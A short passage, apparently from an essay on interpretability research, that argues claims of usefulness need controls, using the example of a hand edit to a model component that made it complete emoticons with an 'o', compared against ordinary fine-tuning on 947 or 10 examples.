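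Claims of usefulness need controls too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a successful hand edit to one piece of a model, which made the model complete emoticons with an "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects than the edit, while fine-tuning on only 10 had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The paper had also picked emoticons because the model seemed to handle them with only a few pieces. Understanding the piece did make it possible to control the behaviour, but fine-tuning on enough examples gave better control without that understanding.
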